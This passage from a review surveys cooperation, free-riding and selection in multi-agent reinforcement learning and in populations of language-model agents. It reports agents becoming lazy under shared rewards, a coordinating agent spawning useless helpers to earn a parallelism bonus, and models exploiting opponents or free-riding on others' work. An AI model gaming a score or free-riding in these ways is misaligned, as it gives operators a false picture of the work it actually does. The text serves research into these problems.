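The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which actions led to a reward. Suppose ten agents each add an equal and independent amount of random variation to the team's total. Each agent's own behaviour then accounts for only a tenth of the variation it observes, so it needs about ten times as many trials to learn what its actions achieve as it would from its own output alone. Until it has had enough trials, it may learn to repeat useless actions because a team-mate happened to do well at the same time.

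Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, found that a shared reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. When they trained two agents as a single system, one became active and the other "lazy". Once the active agent had learned something useful, the other's experiments mostly got in its way and lowered the team's reward. They compared this with a football team in which the weaker player learns not to shoot because its shots so often miss. The lazy agent isn't exploiting anybody, and staying idle may be the best it can do for the team until it has learned more, which it can't do without practice.

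To remedy this, they had the system learn a separate value for each agent's actions, based only on what that agent could see, and trained those values to add up to the team's expected reward. Across seven two-player tasks, this worked much better than training the pair as one system or letting each agent learn directly from the team reward. But in a task where two agents had to carry items through a single narrow corridor, one still became lazy unless both used the same network settings.

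A mixture of shared and individual reward may work better than either alone. Using *SocialJax*, a set of fast versions of these games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) varied the weight given to team-mates' points relative to an agent's own. At a weight of zero, each agent is rewarded only for its own points, and at a weight of one, all agents receive the same reward.

| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
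|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, two closed rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

In Harvest, agents did best with a fully shared reward. In Cleanup, they did best when a team-mate's point counted half as much as their own, with a return of 1,780 compared with 970 under a fully shared reward. Results in Cleanup varied a lot between runs, but that gap is still large. Guo and colleagues suspect that keeping some individual reward makes it easier for agents to see what their own actions achieve.

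Concern for others can also go too far. With a different method, which rewards agents for favouring their team-mates, some Harvest agents left apples for others, and in extreme cases agents picked none. More apples stayed on the map, but the group collected fewer.

### Whether sharing the reward ends suppression

Sharing the reward removes the motive to suppress a team-mate for personal gain, but agents still have a motive to suppress a team-mate whose activity lowers the total. In the five-agent harvest model, a team at full effort brings in only 10. Shutting out two agents raises every member's reward to 18, including the reward of the two shut out. Cutting everyone's effort to 60 per cent has the same effect, so a shared reward gives the agents no reason to prefer one solution over the other.

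Better credit assignment wouldn't change this. Sunehag and colleagues mention "difference rewards", which credit an agent with the team's total minus what the total would have been without it. In the harvest model with all five at full effort, removing one raises the total from 10 to 16, so each agent's difference reward is −6, which strongly encourages it to do less. But once two have stopped entirely, the total is 18, and either one would lower it to 16 by going back to full effort, so the difference reward would keep both idle.

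Guo and colleagues measure cooperation in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map. That number would be high whether all the agents held back or a few kept the others away, so one can't tell from a high score which happened.

In Cleanup, a shared reward tends to produce an unequal division of labour. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that in a team of four trained on the collective reward, one agent learned to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), agents gave away part of their rewards, and one became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and received only its share of what the others earned. Previously selfish agents had to give away roughly 70 to 75 per cent of their rewards before they settled on cooperating in Cleanup, and slightly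 less in Harvest.

The cleaner loses nothing by cleaning while the team shares its rewards. But if an operator trained a team on its total and then copied agents according to how many apples each one picked, the cleaner would not be copied, and the next team would have a dirty river. The operator could avoid this by copying the whole team, but this would also copy any member that had learned to do nothing.

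### Which early results still hold

Newer experiments confirm the basic problem. In SocialJax, individually rewarded agents collected less than a fifth as much in open Harvest as agents that shared their rewards, and they collected nothing in Cleanup. When Guo and colleagues mixed agents from the two kinds of training, a single selfish agent in open Harvest severely harmed the others by taking the last apple in each patch. The restrained agents tended to hold back even more when a selfish one was present, so they lost out both from its harvesting and from their own extra restraint.

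The recovery through exclusion has less support. SocialJax includes a version of Harvest with two closed rooms, where an agent can guard the entrance with a beam. Individually rewarded agents collected only 71 there, compared with 338 under a shared reward. The comparison with Perolat and colleagues' experiment isn't exact, because SocialJax used a different learning method. Its tagged agents also reappear elsewhere on the map, which may reduce pressure on the apples less than the 25-step time-out in the earlier experiment. Still, the result suggests that agents able to exclude one another won't necessarily learn to do so in a way that saves the resource.

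Lazy agents have reappeared among language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a system in which one model plays two roles, a planner and a reasoner, and learns from whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. After training, the reasoner often copied the planner's text or wrote nothing. The researchers measured each role's influence by blocking the model's attention to each step and checking how much the next step changed. The reasoner's influence had fallen well below the planner's. The system's score on a standard set of 500 problems fell only from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent, or three problems, so the loss of influence is stronger evidence of laziness than the drop in score.

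Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the credit for a conversation by its number of turns. Each turn in a successful two-turn conversation gets twice the weight of a turn in a successful four-turn one, so training favours short exchanges in which the reasoner contributes little. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same division should also penalise short failures more heavily, and removing it reduced the laziness but did not end it. Both roles share the same settings, so neither was exploiting the other. An operator who finds an idle agent in a team might therefore need to correct the training rule rather than remove the agent as selfish.

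*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free-riding under a shared reward among five recurring failures in trained teams of language models. In another, a coordinating agent starts helpers that have no useful work to do because it earns a bonus for running tasks in parallel. This games the measurement and could make a team look busier and more cooperative than it is.

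Language models trained on individual reward also learn to exploit others. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained to maximise its own reward began to exploit a fixed opponent, GPT-OSS-120B, after about 50 training steps. As the learner's reward rose, the opponent's fell. The same kind of training led to cooperation when the opponent cooperated with cooperators and retaliated against others. The guilty agents in Cleanup did not protect themselves by retaliating, and kept helping whether or not anyone helped in return.

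*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested much more capable agents, putting current frontier models in groups of five in new versions of Cleanup and Harvest. None fully resolved either dilemma. In Cleanup, one agent wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". The agents saw only the apples they had earned themselves, so they could credit a good result to their own harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made it possible. GPT-6 Sol's groups divided the rewards in Cleanup as evenly as any other model's but earned much less. An operator who scored groups by equality alone would still rank them near the top.

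## Simulated populations bred by group score

Researchers have also bred simulated agents by their group's score, sometimes for thousands of generations. They can copy a group exactly, decide whether its members reproduce before the scoring, and switch off selection between individuals or between groups to see what changes. But simulated agents can only do what the programmer's rules allow, so an experiment may favour restraint only because the agents had no good way to suppress one another.

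### Programs that slowed their own copying

Heather Goldsby and colleagues bred digital organisms in Avida, software in which self-copying programs mutate and compete for space. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes 400 groups of up to 25 organisms each. An organism could speed itself up by performing one of five logical operations. The two easiest doubled its speed, the next two tripled it and the hardest quadrupled it. Each offspring overwrote another member of its parent's group, so the fastest copiers tended to take over.

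Groups competed on how many kinds of task they performed. Each time an average organism had run about 3,000 instructions, the software held 400 tournaments, each between five randomly chosen groups. It copied the winner of each tournament, including all its members, with a few mutations. Goldsby and colleagues ran each of four treatments 30 times. Selection within groups here means that some tasks earned greater rewards than others.

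| Selection | Average kinds of task per group, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Neither level | 0.89 |
| Within groups only | 0.77 |
| Between groups only | 4.46 |
| Both levels | 4.51 |

The two levels of selection were only partly in conflict, because every task gave some reward to the organism that performed it. In a harsher version, each task slowed the organism that performed it to between a quarter and three-quarters of its normal speed. Groups under both levels of selection then performed 3.66 kinds of task, compared with 4.46 under selection between groups alone.

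Migration lowered the average more than infrequent scoring did. The average fell from 4.51 to 3.85 when tournaments happened a fifth as often, to 2.99 when 5 per cent of offspring were born into another group, and to 2.05 when 20 per cent were.

In 11 of the 30 runs with both kinds of selection, groups contained several distinct lineages, which tended to perform different tasks. Such a group could stay mixed only if no lineage replaced the rest. An organism's copying rate is its speed divided by the number of processing steps it uses per offspring. A lineage performing the hardest task ran twice as fast as one performing the easiest, so with equal steps per offspring it would have copied itself twice as fast. But faster organisms used more steps per offspring, so lineages in the same group copied themselves at similar rates.

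Goldsby and colleagues then let copies of these groups evolve without tournaments. More than 85 per cent of the organisms evolved more speed for each step they spent on an offspring, so they were no longer limiting their own reproduction. This is good evidence that they had limited it while selection between groups continued.

In 18 other runs, groups reached a slightly better solution than restraint, with close relatives taking on different tasks. Single-lineage groups averaged 4.60 kinds of task, compared with 4.33 for groups with several lineages. Organisms divided the work mainly by passing a stored number from parent to offspring. Disabling this lowered the average from 4.5 to 3.2, while disabling messages between neighbours made almost no difference.

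### Robots in identical and mixed teams

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, varied both the makeup of the teams and how the software chose parents. In each team, ten simulated robots pushed tokens towards a white wall. A robot could push a small token by itself, and only that robot earned a point for it. A large token needed at least two robots, but every robot in the team earned a point for it, including those that had not helped. A large token therefore earned the team ten points in total, compared with one for a small token.

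A team consisted of either ten copies of one controller or ten different controllers. The software chose controllers as parents in proportion to either their own points or their team's total. Each combination had 100 teams, ran for 300 generations and was repeated 20 times.

| Team and basis of selection | Only small tokens available | Only large tokens available | Both kinds available |
|---|---|---|---|
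| Identical, own points | Good | Best | Best, favouring large tokens |
| Identical, team total | Good | Best | Best, favouring large tokens |
| Mixed, own points | Best | Lower | Lower, favouring small tokens |
| Mixed, team total | Worst | Lower | Lower, favouring large tokens |

When robots in a mixed team were selected on individual points, one that pushed a large token gained no advantage over its team-mates, because they all earned the same point. Pushing a small token put it one point ahead. When selection was based on the team's total, all ten members were equally likely to become parents, so each did best by raising the total. Pushing large tokens was no longer altruistic, which is why robots could evolve to do it even though teams formed at random.

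The mixed teams selected on their total still foraged poorly. The software made each new robot by choosing two successful teams, taking a random member from each and combining their settings. A weak robot in a strong team could therefore become a parent, and its offspring were put in new teams. As in the killifish experiment, this reshuffling broke up the successful groups, so the result doesn't show how well mixed teams would do if an operator copied them whole.

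Mixed teams had an unfair advantage because they tried out ten times as many controllers as identical teams. This seems to explain why they did best when there were only small tokens, since their lead disappeared when Waibel and colleagues made the numbers equal.

The researchers also tried giving five points to each of the two robots that pushed a large token, and nothing to the rest. Mixed teams selected on individual points then did better than mixed teams selected on their total, though still worse than identical teams. In one set of runs with both kinds of token, the researchers went back to shared points after 300 generations. By generation 500 the robots had switched to favouring small tokens and the teams' scores had fallen, because each robot was selected for getting ahead of the others.

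*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a later review, attributes the choice between large and small tokens to whether the robots were related. That is only partly right, because unrelated robots also favoured large tokens when selection was based on the team's total.

But relatedness can be enough for altruism to evolve without a group score. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) let each robot in a group of eight either keep the reward for a food item or split it among the other seven. The researchers set relatedness (r) by varying how many of the eight were copies of one another. With seven copies of one robot and one different robot, 21 of the 28 pairs are identical, so r is 0.75. They tested 25 combinations of relatedness, cost and benefit for 500 generations and chose parents by individual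 fitness.

Sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and nearly disappeared when r was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the two were equal, sharing stayed near 50 per cent on average but varied a lot between populations. Some derivations of the rule assume that mutations have small effects, but the rule worked here even though many had large ones. The experiment was designed so that the benefits of sharing added up, so it didn't test critics' claim that the rule fails when benefits aren't additive.

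### Breeding a motive that the whole group shares

Hughes and colleagues set the strength of agents' envy and guilt by hand in the tagging and apple games. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, bred such motives instead. They kept a population of 50 policies, the networks that choose an agent's actions, and drew five at a time to play 1,000-step games of Cleanup or Harvest. Tagging carried the same fine as in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest.

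Policies learned by reinforcement from the points they earned plus an internal reward from a second, very small network. If f is a list of how much each of the five players has earned recently, with the agent itself first, this reward network computes

u = v₁ max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂·f + b₂),

where the dot means multiplying the entries by their weights and adding them up. Selection changed the weights w, the thresholds b and the multipliers v. Depending on their values, an agent might find its group-mates' success pleasant or unpleasant. In the version that worked best, "recently" meant a running total in which a reward lost half its weight about every 27 steps.

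In the main experiment, all five players in a game used the same reward network. Wang and colleagues copied policies according to the points each one earned, but copied reward networks according to the five players' total. They averaged these scores over roughly the last thousand games, so a reward network couldn't succeed just by being paired with good policies once or twice.

They compared this with several alternatives:

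| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No reward network | Total near 0 | Total near 400 |
| Each agent has its own reward network, random partners | No better | Moderately better |
| No reward network, cooperative agents play together | No better | No better |
| Own reward networks, cooperative agents play together | Very high | Very high |
| Shared reward network, random partners | Very high | Very high |

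Agents in Harvest get a total of 400 by picking apples as fast as they can. Individually owned reward networks failed for the reason the Price equation suggests. A network that makes its owner clean the river lowers the owner's score, so selection on that score removes it. When all five players share a network, none can gain by having a more selfish one, and whether the network is copied depends only on the group's total.

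Putting cooperative agents together helped only when the agents also had a reward network that responded to what others earned. The researchers sorted agents by how much they cleaned in Cleanup and by how far their score fell below the group's average in Harvest. An operator could sort agents this way only with a reliable measure of cooperation, which a shared reward network makes unnecessary.

### Whether the shared motive produced restraint or enforcement

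In Harvest, agents with the successful shared network seem to have kept the apples growing by picking more slowly. On average, they collected apples much later in the game than agents without such a network, and their returns were very equal. They also tagged each other less than agents with individual networks did. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, envious individuals had kept the apples growing mainly through fines.

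The group score helps explain this difference because it subtracted the points lost through tagging from the apples collected. Each tag lowered the score by 51 points, so a reward network that led to frequent fines would have had to save a lot of apples to make up for them. If the score had counted only apples, selection might well have favoured more policing.

Low tagging doesn't rule out enforcement, because agents that expect a fine may stop overpicking and so rarely receive one. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by disabling the beam after training, as Perolat and colleagues did in their version of Harvest. The final networks also leave some doubt, because in Harvest v₁ and v₂ had opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues suggest may have helped prevent overpicking by others. Agents may have enjoyed the group's success up to some rate of harvesting and disliked anything faster.

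In Cleanup, selection by group score mostly favoured helping. The agents' internal reward came largely from other players' earnings, and they rarely tagged each other. Earnings were less equal than in Harvest even when the total was high, perhaps because a group needs some members to clean while others pick.

Wang and colleagues caution that this isn't a standard case of group selection, because policies kept changing partners and reward networks. It is closer to selecting a social norm by how well groups do while following it. An agent could still be copied for free-riding, but it would then learn under its next group's reward network.

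The experiment is also old for this field. Its agents were tiny, and they knew exactly how much everyone else had earned. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies learners that do without this information, and shows in one example how the choice of score matters. When the Cleanup learners were chosen for the highest collective return, the resulting group had a clear top earner and a clear bottom earner. Members earned similar amounts in the group chosen by Nash welfare, which multiplies their returns instead of adding them.

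Suppose one pair of agents earns 19 and 2 while another earns 10 each. The unequal pair has the higher total, 21 to 20, but the equal pair has the higher product, 100 to 38. In the five-agent harvest model, shutting out two agents would make the product zero. Nash welfare, which is based on this product, rises when any member gains, as long as nobody has zero, whereas a score based only on the worst-off member doesn't rise when others gain.

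Selection happened only once, among trained learners, with no further generations. At every group size tested, a learner that could see others' true rewards had the highest total, and one that could not had the highest Nash welfare.

### Populations that grow where their members do well

Selection can also act on groups through their size. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, divided 960 agents among 60 "islands", each a separate copy of a game. Agents of the same "species" shared one policy network. If a species earned more per member on one island than on others, more of its members went there in later games. Each species kept the same total number of agents, so this was closer to migration than to reproduction.

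One game contained two kinds of shrub, each of which slowed the other's growth. Agents earned more by eating the same kind repeatedly. A specialist therefore helped agents that ate the other kind by clearing shrubs that slowed the growth of their food. Four species of 240 agents did better than one species of 960, in total and per agent, because different species could learn different specialities. A single network had to learn both specialities and how to choose between them.

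Specialists gave up nothing by helping, because the help was a side effect of eating the food that brought them the most reward. In a second version, one speciality brought much more reward than the other, which created a conflict over who should do which, and four species again did better. But no island had a group score that decided whether all its members stayed or left. The results show that adjusting numbers can help agents find complementary roles, but they do not show that selection between groups favours help that leaves the helper worse off.

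In another game, crowding led agents to explore more. They played clams that could settle immediately for a modest reward or swim a long way to richer places. Agents trained alone always took the modest reward. On crowded islands, neighbouring clams interfered with each other's feeding, so agents swam further and found the rich places. Some of this effect came from crowding alone. Groups fixed at 32 agents also found the rich places, but less consistently, and eventually stopped going there. An operator who lets successful teams grow may therefore get better strategies through competition for space, without any cooperation.

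Selection can also change how agents learn. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, simulated learners that chose whether to contribute to a common pool. Agents died at random, and agents with higher individual payoffs were more likely to supply the replacements. The inherited trait was "temperature", which controls how often an agent tries actions other than the one it currently rates highest. Selection raised temperature, lowered it or moved it to a middle value, depending on how the pool's payoff rose with contributions.

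Even without selection, agents that learned imperfectly could appear to cooperate. In one game, an agent that contributed gave up 1 and got back only 0.9, yet with some learning settings agents contributed 85 per cent of the time. If an operator copied such agents and then changed their learning settings, the cooperation might disappear. Mintz and Fu's model has a single group and selects individuals, so it can't show which learning settings a group score would favour.

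### Roles that the group score requires

*Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2026) combined a group score with births and deaths inside the group. Its simulated animals could gain energy by grazing, which required moving more slowly than the group's average. They could also gain it through touch, because when two animals touched, energy moved from the richer to the poorer. An animal reproduced if its energy stayed high for long enough and died if its energy stayed too low.

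The members of each group shared part of their controller and a network that guided mutation. The rest of the controller differed between animals, and selection within each group acted on it. The software scored 50 groups on the energy they grazed minus the energy they spent, plus a smaller bonus for long-lived members. It used the best 30 per cent to generate settings for the next 50 groups, and repeated this for 2,000 generations.

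Both ways of getting energy persisted. Individual animals switched between them, but the share of the group in each role became fairly stable. Energy received by contact rose over the generations even though it was not part of the score. When Chaturvedi and colleagues replaced the evolved mutation network with random noise, groups did only slightly worse. When they also replaced the evolved shared controller with a random one, groups gained almost no energy.

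Chaturvedi and colleagues present this as a way to avoid exhausting a common resource, but grazing in their model doesn't use up any stock of food. The grazing rule also makes some variety in speed unavoidable, because if every animal moves at the same speed, none is slower than average and the group grazes nothing. Some members have to move faster for others to graze, and the fast ones probably survive partly on energy from contact.

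Contact between a rich animal and a poor one could be help or exploitation. The rich animal can avoid the transfer only by keeping away, so the poor one might benefit by chasing it. Because one animal's gain is another's loss, the transfer affects the group's score only if it changes how long animals live or how much they graze and move.

### When the contest itself penalises cooperation

So far, more cooperation has generally meant a better group score. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) studied a case where it doesn't. The model arranged 1,000 groups of about a hundred individuals in a ring. Individuals played a Prisoner's Dilemma within their group, in which each unit of cooperation lowered the giver's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 2.5. Each group also played the same game against its two neighbours,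 using its members' average cooperation as its strategy. A more cooperative group therefore gave up more of its own payoff and added more to its rivals'.

Selection inside groups always reduced cooperation. When groups met at random, selection between them reduced it as well. Whether cooperation could survive on the ring depended on the model's rule for which groups divided and which disappeared.

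A border between a long row of fully cooperative groups and a long row of selfish ones shows why. With the costs and benefits above, the groups nearest the border score as follows:

| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| Cooperative, one place back from the border | 1.5 |
| Cooperative, at the border | 0.25 |
| Selfish, at the border | 1.25 |
| Selfish, one place back from the border | 0 |

Suppose that groups with higher scores divide more often, and that a group replaces a random neighbour when it divides. At the border, the selfish group scores 1.25 and the cooperative one 0.25, so the selfish group divides more often and the selfish row advances. In the simulations, cooperation disappeared under this rule even with no selection inside groups, and it disappeared faster when selection between groups was stricter.

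Now suppose that the dividing group replaces its lower-scoring neighbour. The cooperative group at the border replaces the selfish group there (1.25) rather than the cooperative group behind it (1.5). The selfish group at the border replaces the selfish group behind it (0) rather than the cooperative group (0.25). So only the cooperative row can advance. Under this rule, Ispolatov and colleagues found that cooperation could persist even when selection inside groups worked against it, provided that selection was not too strong.

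Cooperation still depended on how strongly high-scoring groups were favoured to divide. When selection inside groups was fairly strong, a mild preference for high scorers across the whole ring produced the most cooperation. Otherwise, choosing the dividing group at random produced the most. In a variant where a group died first and its better neighbour replaced it, cooperation was always highest when the group that died was chosen at random.

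An operator who ranks all teams on their results against one another and always copies the overall winner could therefore select against cooperation. But the model assumes that individuals are as cooperative with rival groups as with their own. Agents that can tell team-mates from rivals might learn to help only team-mates. A contest between teams would then favour helping team-mates and possibly hostility towards rivals, so local comparisons might not be needed to preserve cooperation within teams.

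In a related model, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) studied people rather than AI agents. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* reports that letting AI do most of one's creative work spreads under individual selection, but using it only for guidance can win if people learn mostly from their own group.

### How the simulations compare with the animals

Three differences between the experiments account for much of what evolved.

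| Experiment | Members of a group | Breeding before the group is scored | What the score rewards | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetles selected for low numbers | Different, though increasingly related | Yes | Few adults | Cannibalism, low fecundity or slow development |
| Hens | Same father | No | Survival and eggs | Longer lives and less fighting |
| Digital organisms | Near-copies or several lineages | Yes | Variety of tasks | Division of labour, with restraint between lineages |
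| Identical robots | Exact copies | No | Points from tokens | Pushing large tokens together |
| Agents with a shared reward network | Different policies, same motive | No | Apples minus fines | Slower picking in Harvest, cleaning in Cleanup |

Breeding inside the group usually makes restraint harder to maintain, as it did for the beetles. The digital organisms were an exception because of how their groups were scored. If one lineage had overwritten the others, the group would have lost the tasks those lineages performed, and therefore tournaments. If groups had been scored on average speed, the same takeover would have helped, because a group is fastest when every member performs the hardest task.

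Making team members alike helped the robots, just as housing half-siblings together had helped the quail. When all the members were copies, it also didn't matter whether selection used individual points or the team total, because both measured the same settings.

Moving members between groups held back the mixed robot teams and the digital organisms, and probably the killifish too. But Wang and colleagues could reshuffle policies in every game because they were selecting the reward network, which stayed the same for all five players.

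The beetles could already eat each other's young before Wade began selecting them, and the hens could already peck each other. The robots had no comparable way to harm a team-mate, and the digital organisms harmed one another mainly by reproducing. Success without suppression is therefore weaker evidence in the robot and digital-organism experiments than in Harvest, where agents could tag their rivals.

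## Selection among language-model agents

An operator can breed language-model agents without retraining the model behind them. Much of an agent's behaviour depends on its system prompt, a text that the model reads before each task, so copying the prompt reproduces much of that behaviour. A model can also mutate the prompt by rewording it. In most experiments so far, researchers copied or removed agents according to each agent's own results, so selection acted on individuals. Other researchers have trained or redesigned whole teams on a shared score, usually without discarding any teams.

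### Survivors advising newcomers

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes reported an early experiment of this kind in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve agents played a game in which they could donate resources to one another. The six richest survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This went on for ten generations. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Claude populations cooperated at a rate of around 80 to 90 per cent throughout. GPT-4 populations started at around 70 per cent and declined, while Gemini populations were often below 60 per cent.

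Selection acted on individual agents, and all twelve belonged to a single population, so no groups competed. It is also unclear how much selection contributed to any increase in generosity. Each newcomer wrote a new strategy, so a model that tends to be generous could have made its population more generous even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that their design couldn't rule this out.

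### A market with a no-selection control

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered one arithmetic problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

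In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Reworded copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced agents that ran out of money. In the no-selection condition, the software replaced two random agents per round with reworded copies of other random agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

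| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The third condition, in which nobody selected anything, provides a baseline for the other two, as the unselected lines did in Wade's beetle experiment. Accuracy rose by 57 points with selection in the market with fines, but it also rose by 29 points without selection, probably because reworded prompts tend to be more elaborate. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant over ten runs and could be chance. The safer estimate of what selection added is the 27-point gap between 94 per cent with selection and 67 per cent without it. In the other market, selection worked against any such upward drift and left accuracy 57 points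 below the no-selection condition.

Accuracy collapsed in the market with a charge per token because the model multiplies large numbers much better when it writes out the steps, and those steps use tokens. An agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth round, even if all its answers were correct. By the end, prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from one founder.

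The agents couldn't have planned any of this, because they had no memory and never learned the payment rule. Selection acted only on individuals, but selecting by team score could have the same side effect. If an operator scores a team by its output minus its computing costs, selection could remove any behaviour that adds to those costs without showing up in the output, including checks that one agent makes on another's work.

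### 512 users copying one another

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups large enough that agents can't keep track of one another. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. They requested a "Collective" attitude half the time, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and a "Selfish" attitude the other half. The model described each strategy in ordinary language, then turned it into code. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

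In each of 20 rounds, a player either cooperated or didn't. It could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones. The games were:

- **Public goods.** Each player can keep one unit or contribute it. Contributions double, and all players share the result equally.
- **Collective risk.** Each player can keep one unit or contribute it. If at least half the players contribute, everyone receives two units.
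- **Common pool.** Players harvest a stock that regrows, either moderately or intensively. If everyone harvests intensively at the start, the stock never recovers.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users played in random groups of either 4 or 64 until each had played at least four games. Each user then compared earnings with one other random user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. Users copied an equal earner half the time, and the largest possible gap in earnings raised this only to 73 per cent. A user who switched drew a new program of the copied type, not the other user's exact strategy. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0, the lowest total a group could earn, to 100 per cent, the highest.

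| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

Selection in this experiment acted on individual users, not groups. But a user's earnings depended on their group, so differences between groups could still affect who got copied. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is why Collective users did better in groups of four. If half the users are Collective, the chance that a random group consists entirely of them is about one in 16 for groups of four and about one in 18 quintillion for groups of 64.

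But chance variation can't be the whole explanation, because random grouping is not enough to favour altruism. In a four-person public goods game, a contributor gives up one unit and gets only half a unit back.

Most Collective programs stop contributing when too few others contribute, which can make up for this. In groups of four, Gemini's Collective programs came closest on average to the rule of contributing only if all three others did so in the previous round. A player that joins three others following this rule earns 2 units a round, or 40 over the whole game, if it always contributes. If it never contributes, it earns 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19, or 21.5 in total. In a group of 64, one player makes little difference to the number of contributors, so its free-riding rarely leads the others to stop.

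One robustness check supports this reading. When users played 16 games per generation instead of four, a lucky draw of partners mattered less, but the shares of Collective users stayed almost the same, so Collective programs must have done reasonably well on average in small groups, not only in a few lucky ones.

The 91 per cent welfare in the common-pool game was also due in large part to the choice of model. By the end, 84 per cent of users in groups of four had Gemini, and they were split almost evenly between the two attitudes. Gemini's programs preserved the stock in groups of that size whatever the mix of attitudes. When the researchers made imitation more sensitive to earnings, the Collective share fell but welfare rose, because more users switched to Gemini. An operator could easily mistake this rise in welfare for the spread of a cooperative attitude.

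### Why the collective-risk game was different

In the collective-risk game, groups of four did much better than groups of 64, but only 18 per cent of users were Collective. This is because contributions beyond the threshold achieve nothing. Four contributors earn 8 units a round between them, while two contributors and two free-riders earn 10. The best group is therefore mixed, and a group of only eager contributors has less of an advantage to pass on. Collective programs tended to contribute too often, which let Selfish ones keep their unit without endangering the threshold.

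Welfare in groups of 64 was 23 per cent, slightly below the 24 per cent a group scores if nobody contributes. Such a group scores above zero because zero is set at the worst possible outcome, in which 31 players contribute, one too few, and give up their units for nothing. The 23 per cent is therefore no sign of partial success, although it is higher than the 4 per cent in the public goods game.

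The models were small and inexpensive, and Willis and colleagues used low reasoning effort to limit costs. More importantly for the question of suppression, players could not exclude, fine or identify one another. The results show how group size affects help and restraint when players have no other way to improve the group's result.

Other experiments have found more durable cooperation under individual selection. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), cooperative strategies survived in populations of 12 that played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can retaliate directly against a partner. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* used the same game with 50 GPT-4o agents, whose prompts multiplied and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, though its stability depended heavily on the network that determined who played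 whom.

### Selection at a single table

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a different collective-risk game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* and let the models make every move. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep their remaining units. Otherwise, they lose all their remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player.

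Within one game, a player who contributes less than another has higher expected earnings, whether or not the group reaches the target (unless p is 1). Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to the rest of its group, often contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If it does this while the other five players contribute 20 units each, the pool ends at 118, 2 short of the target. If p is 0.9, Qwen's expected earnings are a tenth of its remaining 22 units, or 2.2, and the others' are 2 each. If Qwen had contributed 2 more units in the last round, all six players would have kept 20. Withholding those units lowers its expected earnings by 17.8 but leaves them 0.2 above the others'.

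Huynh and colleagues measured what five models earned in many such mixed games and used those earnings to calculate which models would spread if agents copied higher earners. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At a p of 0.9, the selected models would reach the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for models chosen at random. Selection acted on individuals, and the between-group term in the Price equation was zero because there was only one group.

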